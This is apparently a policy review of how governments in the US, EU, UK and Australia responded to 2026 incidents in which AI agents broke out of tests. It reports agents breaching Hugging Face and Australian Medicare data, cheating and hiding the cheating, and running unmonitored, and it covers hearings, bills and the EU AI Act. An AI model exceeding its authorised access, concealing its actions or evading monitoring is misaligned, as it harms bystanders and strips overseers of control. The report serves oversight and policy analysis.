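Most of the earlier cases were also evidence of a different danger. People chose the targets in the espionage campaign and the Mexican attacks, so officials could reasonably treat them as crimes committed with a new tool. Mythos Preview escaped because a simulated user told it to try. The closest earlier parallel on the list is an attack on a Mexican water utility. The security firm Dragos found that Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment and worked out a possible way in, although the attackers weren't trying to reach them. But people were still running that attack. According to the essay, OpenAI's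 case was more serious than Anthropic's because the models exploited a previously unknown flaw.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggests another explanation, that the incidents had a cumulative effect. He told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not have led to regulation on its own, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American officials. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, which followed within about two weeks, must also have made it harder to dismiss OpenAI's case as a fluke. On this view, the warnings that people appeared to ignore in the spring may have had a delayed effect.

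These explanations are compatible, and one attack is too little evidence to choose between them. But if the essay is even partly right, the attention a warning gets depends heavily on the company with the most to lose from it. That adds to Cotra's worry, because an incident may get no reaction if the developer says nothing about it or reports it on page 200 of a technical document.

### What the polls can show

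By autumn most Americans were uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which cites that poll, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one.

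These figures cannot show that the summer's incidents made people more worried. A poll taken in September or October doesn't measure how worried the same people were in June. Someone who has never heard of Hugging Face can also think AI is developing too fast because of its effect on jobs, schools or electricity bills. Even a clear rise since the spring would have several possible causes, including the alarm over Mythos.

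To measure the effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same people the same question before and after 21 July. It would also help to compare people who had heard about the incidents with people who had not, though those who follow AI news probably already held different views. The earlier study in which sceptics said how far a disaster would change their estimate of the risk at least recorded a starting point.

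Public polls also survey the wrong people for some definitions of a warning shot. Kokotajlo's definition depends on sceptics in places such as governments and AI research, and a sample of the general public contains very few of them.

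## July to December 2026: Congress and the White House

On 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, no federal rule governed how developers contained models during testing. Seven weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered a voluntary review of models nearing release, but officials were still designing it.

### Executive Order 14409 and models that are never released

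The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the review, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers could choose whether to give the government early access to a model. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions reports that the White House had edited the text in response to industry concerns. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could still become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

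Because that access leads up to a release, the order doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack shows how large that gap is. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly two weeks while federal testers at CAISI ran additional safety tests. The preview began on 26 June, so it must have ended at about the time the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. But the research model that powered most of the agents had no release date, and nothing in the order would have brought it to the government's attention.

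The review of Sol was not formally binding either. A White House official said the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light", because "no such permission is required or granted".

By the end of July, officials had sent developers a draft of the review's standards but had not published one. The administration was also considering an independent body to vet AI models, based on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Meanwhile, CAISI's director left after three months in the job.

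On 4 August five Democratic senators put nine questions to the administration about how the order would work, including which officials would make decisions, under what legal powers, and how a company could appeal. In the letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published, they argue that only a law passed by Congress can make the process predictable, and they cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the government to act. But their questions are about restricting access to models, not about how developers contain them during tests.

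### The letters of July and August

Members of Congress could also question the companies directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington in the last week of July and was due to meet Senator Warner. On 30 July J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the attack had not yet led to significant congressional oversight. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) asked for immediate hearings and all relevant records, especially those from the days between Hugging Face shutting the agents out and OpenAI noticing them.

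The next day, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican chairman Andy Ogles and senior Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked Altman for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They set no deadline. They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened, and that safeguards on commercial models can stop defenders from using them, as Hugging Face had found. There is no public account of the briefing.

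Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta a more searching letter on 7 August (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked whether the task was solvable, whether Meta had told the model not to get around the rules, and whether the company had re-run the model from earlier points to find out why it attacked. Anthropic and AISI later learned the most about their own incidents from re-runs like these. She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure before something worse happened. The letter set a deadline of 7 September for Meta's reply, and no reply is known.

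Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent the longest list of questions on 10 August. In their letter, they asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Several questions went beyond the attack itself, including how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had exceeded its permissions, and which internal systems would let a model that got into them influence the training or testing of its successors.

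They also raised OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to release a model that it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The model lacked certain safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, prescribed. The company justified this by saying that the model could not work alone for long periods. According to the letter, OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

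OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and referred the members to published material, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, its own report of 26 August, and reports by METR and Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog. These sources answered many of the 23 questions. They gave a timeline, distinguished the two models, established that nobody had been monitoring the tests, and explained what the agents were looking for.

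In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine matters that it had left open. Most concerned the company's conduct:

- OpenAI had not counted the times its models had reached the internet without permission, or said how many other unauthorised actions it had disclosed to anyone.
- It had not confirmed or denied reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests.
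- It had not said how it classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, or whether the required safeguards were in place before the test.
- It had not released the agents' task prompt and scoring incentives, or explained what became of the credentials and data they took.
- It had made no commitment to hold back from AI that can improve itself until it had safeguards to prevent a repeat.

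Casar also complained that, in its reply, OpenAI named no law enforcement or government agency it had shared information with, although the company had told Bloomberg it had been in touch with such authorities. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI handed over some of the logs on 31 August, but Casar, who received the reply, wrote that the company had failed to release them.

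OpenAI later provided a little more information by publishing 19 cases of misbehaviour in September and October, but it did not give a total. Casar had set a new deadline of 15 September, but he and his co-signers were in the House minority and could not issue subpoenas.

### Two senators write on 9 September

Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked seven questions about what had become known since Casar's first letter and requested answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned of its agents' posts on the German wiki, why it had limited METR and Redwood to such a short period, and when it had informed the board's safety committee.

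Blumenthal also objected to the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI itself described the new model as "less monitorable". Researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the July investigation, had warned that changes in how Astra reasons could make such an investigation harder to repeat. This was probably the most important point in the letter, because the August investigation relied on the agents' written reasoning, and investigators would have much less to read if later models did more of their thinking in a form that people cannot follow.

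Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, sent the other letter, which opened a formal investigation. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that Hawley asked 16 questions and demanded a wide range of documents by 1 October. The questions covered every case since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

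Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue, which he called "reckless". He cited the METR and Redwood report, but that report did not establish when OpenAI knew, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out. OpenAI's account of the alert on 27 June is better evidence for the charge, though it concerns an earlier run than the run in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

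In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety" and that the company had already published a detailed report. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess its models.

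Mother Jones thought the investigation looked like a mild concession to public opposition and predicted that OpenAI would not fully comply. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Any answers OpenAI gave Hawley have not become public.

### OpenAI asks for rules

Also on 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the main requests:

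- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements
- clear rules on reporting incidents
- compulsory monitoring for misalignment
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- compulsory alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote about building global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The company emailed congressional offices the same day to urge them to act.

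Critics suspected the company's motives. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large developers can afford audits and monitoring more easily than small competitors, and they have the staff to help write the standards. Mother Jones similarly complains that companies are keen to regulate themselves, but on terms quite different from those their critics want. Hawley later said "no, no, no" to proposals that would let AI companies help write the rules or exempt them from antitrust law.

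These suspicions are reasonable, but some of the proposals would have been inconvenient for OpenAI. The duty to give notice would probably have applied to the agents' takeover of its package service in June, which California's law did not cover. The duty's usefulness would depend largely on who received the notice and how quickly. The proposed alignment tests are weaker because they take place before deployment and could miss a model kept for research. OpenAI's own November rules go further by requiring a review before staff use a model.

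### The White House Accord

The administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, and a separate internal team would check that the monitoring worked. Outside auditors would assess the company, and an independent committee of its board would review the auditors' reports.

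One clause deals directly with the summer's incidents, saying that companies' controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. Because the accord covers training, it applies on paper to models that a company never releases, unlike the June order. The internal checking team might also have helped in July, since part of its job would have been to notice that OpenAI's monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs.

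The accord has no penalties, and its four points do not include reporting incidents to the government. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves." Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) also quotes Elon Musk, who described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this was better than companies assessing only their own work. The accord states that some of its measures may later become law.

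### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The next day, Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to Hawley, so the senators heard about the attack mainly from people outside OpenAI. The fullest account is Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

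Chris Painter, METR's president, summarised the investigators' findings and called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat and hide the cheating. He said human supervision is difficult because agents now finish tasks that would take experts days, and they do so much so fast that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave.

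"These are our warning shots," said Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and that their abilities were improving faster than the means of monitoring them. He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development, which would cover internal models that a pre-release review misses.

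Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read models' reasoning. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already found reasoning that was only partly in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn called training another model to translate it a "very brittle solution".

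Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that companies could put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", with little direct human supervision. His definition of a warning shot requires influential sceptics to become much more worried about existential risk, and it is hard to say whether Hawley meets it. Hawley's September letter cited researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but at the hearing he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity. He wanted to make companies liable for the damage their agents do, which he could support without settling that question. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* says this put him at odds with many Republicans.

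Some of the evidence concerned misuse. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described the attack on the Mexican water utility, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The remedies he proposed, such as more staff and money for small utilities, would also help against AI agents that attack without being told to.

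### Would safeguards help China?

The senators disagreed most about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slower development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted safeguards but no pause, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said the country had to stay competitive.

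Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. This is a good reason to expect China to control its agents, but not to expect it to develop them more slowly, because its leaders could want both strict control and rapid progress.

At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argued that China was not the only potential adversary because the United States might be building another at home, misaligned AI. If Turner is right, winning the AI race would not be enough to make the country safe. But people who doubt that models will ever seek power have no reason to accept his premise, and the summer's incidents are weak evidence for it.

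The dispute matters less for most of the measures witnesses proposed. A company can report incidents, monitor tests and seal off sandboxes without giving up its lead, though this takes money and some time. But Peters and Ernst have a serious point about an open-ended pause, unless China agrees to one as well.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. By early December, Hawley's subcommittee was not known to have issued a subpoena, obtained testimony from Altman or published a report.

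### Compulsion from elsewhere

New York's city council had more success in getting OpenAI to appear. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath at its hearing. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), the council speaker, Julie Menin, said that all but Meta had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceX's AI business did not attend, despite a subpoena.

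The companies' answers frustrated Menin. She asked about legal liability when a model causes death or serious financial harm, and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a cataclysmic event. In response to the threat, OpenAI had sent its head of policy development and operations instead of the chief executive, whom the Senate wanted.

The strongest known federal action came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders similar to subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the demands followed an investigation the agency began in the summer. In demands of more than 50 pages each, the FTC asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News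 International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intended to question senior executives under oath.

These demands may produce the internal records that members of Congress did not get, but the FTC's inquiry is narrower. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has used that power against firms that failed to protect customers' data. It could therefore ask whether OpenAI misled customers about how well it controlled its models. The harm to Hugging Face fits that approach less well, because the company was a bystander to a test. The FTC had announced no findings by early December.

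Federal prosecutors are not known to have brought charges over any of the incidents, although Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hacking laws usually require proof that a person intended the crime.

### The bills

Members of Congress had also introduced several bills on advanced AI. None of those in the table is known to have passed either chamber by early December.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
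|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory federal evaluation of advanced AI, run by the Department of Energy, before deployment | No vote reported |
| Secure AI Development Act (21 July) | Warner (Democrat) | A framework for testing models before deployment, voluntary incident reporting | No vote reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act (23 July) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down powerful models, government power to order this, incident reports, fines of up to $20 million per violation | No vote reported |
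| FRONTIER Act (23 July) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting, one national standard | In committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
| Ban on "superintelligent AI" (announced in September) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban on developing or deploying such systems, pause on advanced development until a regulator sets safety rules | No vote reported |

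The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's first public notice of the attack, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). In August, Representative Ted Lieu argued that the hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

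The kill switch would have made little difference in July because OpenAI could already stop its agents. The power to order its use would have made little difference either, because the government didn't know about the attack. The bill's duty to report incidents, which Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions, addresses what went wrong more directly.

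The FRONTIER Act is the main attempt at a national reporting system. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The sponsors wanted one national standard to prevent states from setting different rules on catastrophic risk. That standard could have displaced the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, and if it was weak, officials might then have known less than before.

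In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirement would cover some of the internal work that is exempt from rules that apply only once a model is released.

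A narrower reporting measure got further than any of these bills. In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass its annual defence bill, which would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses. The programme would protect whistleblowers but would not require companies to report on their own tests.

Another bill, from members of both parties, would clarify how antitrust law applies when developers share information about the risks of their models. Hawley's objection to an antitrust exemption is sensible if the exemption would let competitors agree on prices or release dates, but less persuasive if it would only let them share warnings about how agents behave.

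### The president's position and the new Congress

Trump's statements about the danger of AI changed several times during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). The name follows a 29 September order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

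According to CBS News, the force is meant to coordinate with the federal government on AI and consult consumers, public interest groups and others. That description doesn't mention any power to investigate an incident or stop a test.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). His tone had changed more than his policy. The June order and the September accord both left developers free to decline. The government's one forceful intervention was another June order, which restricted Anthropic's models and concerned misuse.

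Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the elections of 3 November, which may change what Congress can find out. They will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that the party plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. But this will have to compete for time with a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and its exports to China, the focus of many of the investigations that Democrats promised in late November.

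House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its chairs, Nathaniel Moran, is a Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, and another, George Whitesides, signed Casar's August letter. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and to inform Congress. As an informal group, it cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on people being willing to talk. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

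## August to December 2026: the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from AI developers and fine those that refuse. At the time, members of the US Congress were sending AI companies letters that the companies could legally ignore, and Britain and Australia had no power comparable to the Commission's. British officials test models by agreement with their developers. Australian ministers found out in September that an OpenAI agent had got into their government's health data in June.

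### What developers must report in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm from cyberattacks and loss of control. Under Article 55, these companies must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Sending a report does not count as admitting fault.

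The Act sets no reporting deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code but Meta has not, so Meta has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

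These categories are much broader than California's. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that injure someone or form part of a catastrophe, but a break-in at a single company could be reportable in the EU even if nobody was hurt and the losses were modest.

The European rules are less clear about misbehaviour that does no measurable harm, such as the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki. The agents stole nothing there, so neither deadline obviously applies. OpenAI still reported the episode, and in September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission had received the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because the agents began posting in May, and people at OpenAI may have noticed by late June.

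### Models still under test

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's German article *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Their case is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release.

A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies. Hugging Face is a fairly good test case for this reading because,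 although it is an American company, three French entrepreneurs founded it and it has an office in Paris.

Under the official's reading, the Act would not have applied when OpenAI's agents took over the company's own package service in June, because they affected no one in the EU market. It would have applied only when the agents reached Hugging Face two weeks later, which was too late to prevent the break-in.

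People familiar with the Commission's plans made a different argument in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks from developing their models, which supports this argument. This reading would also let the Commission act before anyone outside the companies was harmed.

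The Commission may still need to show that the Act covered at least one of the models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol is the more likely to be covered, because outsiders were already using it, but it powered few of the agents.

### What the Commission did with its powers

The Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

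The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

An order to withdraw a model would have achieved little in July, because the model behind most of the attack was not on the market. The power to demand information is more useful for internal models, and by early December it was the only power the Commission was known to have used in response to the incidents.

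OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission privately before announcing their incidents, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests, asking developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

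On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The panel then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, but Bloomberg dates the Commission's inquiries to October.

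The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, and say whether any breach had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, but has not published them. Representative Casar had asked OpenAI for a similar count in August and did not get one.

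On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with the Trump administration, which had threatened the EU with tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

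AISI examines most leading Western models before release, but only with the companies' consent. It cannot penalise a developer that refuses examination or ignores its findings. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain might legislate if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

British officials can lose access to a model because of a decision by its developer or by a foreign government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

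In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control. The changes would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews of serious incidents.

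Because the plan includes near misses, it could cover events such as the June takeover of OpenAI's package service, which harmed no outsider. Whether it does depends on who has to report. Part of the plan concerns essential services, such as power and water, and a rule that applied only to those services would miss a developer's internal tests.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the minister had announced no new power, timetable or duty on developers, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). This objection became partly outdated later in October, when *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had proposed a new clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause could be hard to enforce against a company in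 California that refused to cooperate, unless it had staff or customers in Britain that it did not want to lose.

A House of Commons committee published a longer list of problems on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British regulation, including:

- the lack of legal powers to get access to models
- controls on internal use and training, with containment rules that someone can enforce
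- compulsory incident reporting
- a power to stop a model
- protection for whistleblowers.

The committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, argued that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI and that the country would not adopt AI widely without that trust.

Some members of Parliament wanted to go much further. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around human authorities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably would not qualify, because they got around one company's controls and did not come close to overpowering a state.

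The bill has no government backing and is unlikely to become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a dedicated AI bill, but ministers had not introduced one by early December.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare data

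On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on health, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It collected some public information but also got around access restrictions and reached private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI said its review found no access to patient records.

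The agent in the Medicare breach was collecting health statistics, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. The breach is therefore useful evidence that agents may use unauthorised means in ordinary work, even though it did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. In the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the agents had been told to break into something and attacked the wrong target, so a sceptic could blame the nature of the exercise.

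Medicare was one of several government sites involved. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports breaches of at least four Australian government websites, while Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed three.

OpenAI says it did not learn of the breach until August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, through a low-level public email inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before this formal notice. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not.

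Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable", though minor in its effects, and expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. He also raised the breach in a speech to the United Nations on 24 September. Three days earlier, Australia and more than 20 other countries, including Singapore, had backed an appeal by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister to bring frontier models under control.

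The government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law. According to Head Topics, the agent had not broken any Australian law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

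In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The main measures are:

- compulsory safety and security standards for AI developers
- a new regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties
- a deadline for companies to report breaches and other harm caused by their models
- a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent serious wrongdoing by an AI model.

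Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, which would partly answer the objection that reporting duties discourage companies from searching for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents. For now, they decide whether to disclose such intrusions.

The length of the reporting deadline is undecided. Other Australian rules already give companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If a similar deadline had started when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, the government would have known about it by 3 September, a week earlier than it did. But OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the breach, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

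### Could officials have found out without the developer's consent?

Of the three, only the EU had a law in force by early December that required developers to tell officials about AI incidents.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report AI incidents | Yes, for the most capable models, but companies may dispute that it covers tests | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
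| Power to demand information from developers | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Proposed | Planned |
| Power to test a model without the developer's agreement | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Proposed | Planned |
| How officials learned of incidents | From developers and the press | From developers, and from AISI's own tests | From OpenAI, 84 days after the Medicare breach |

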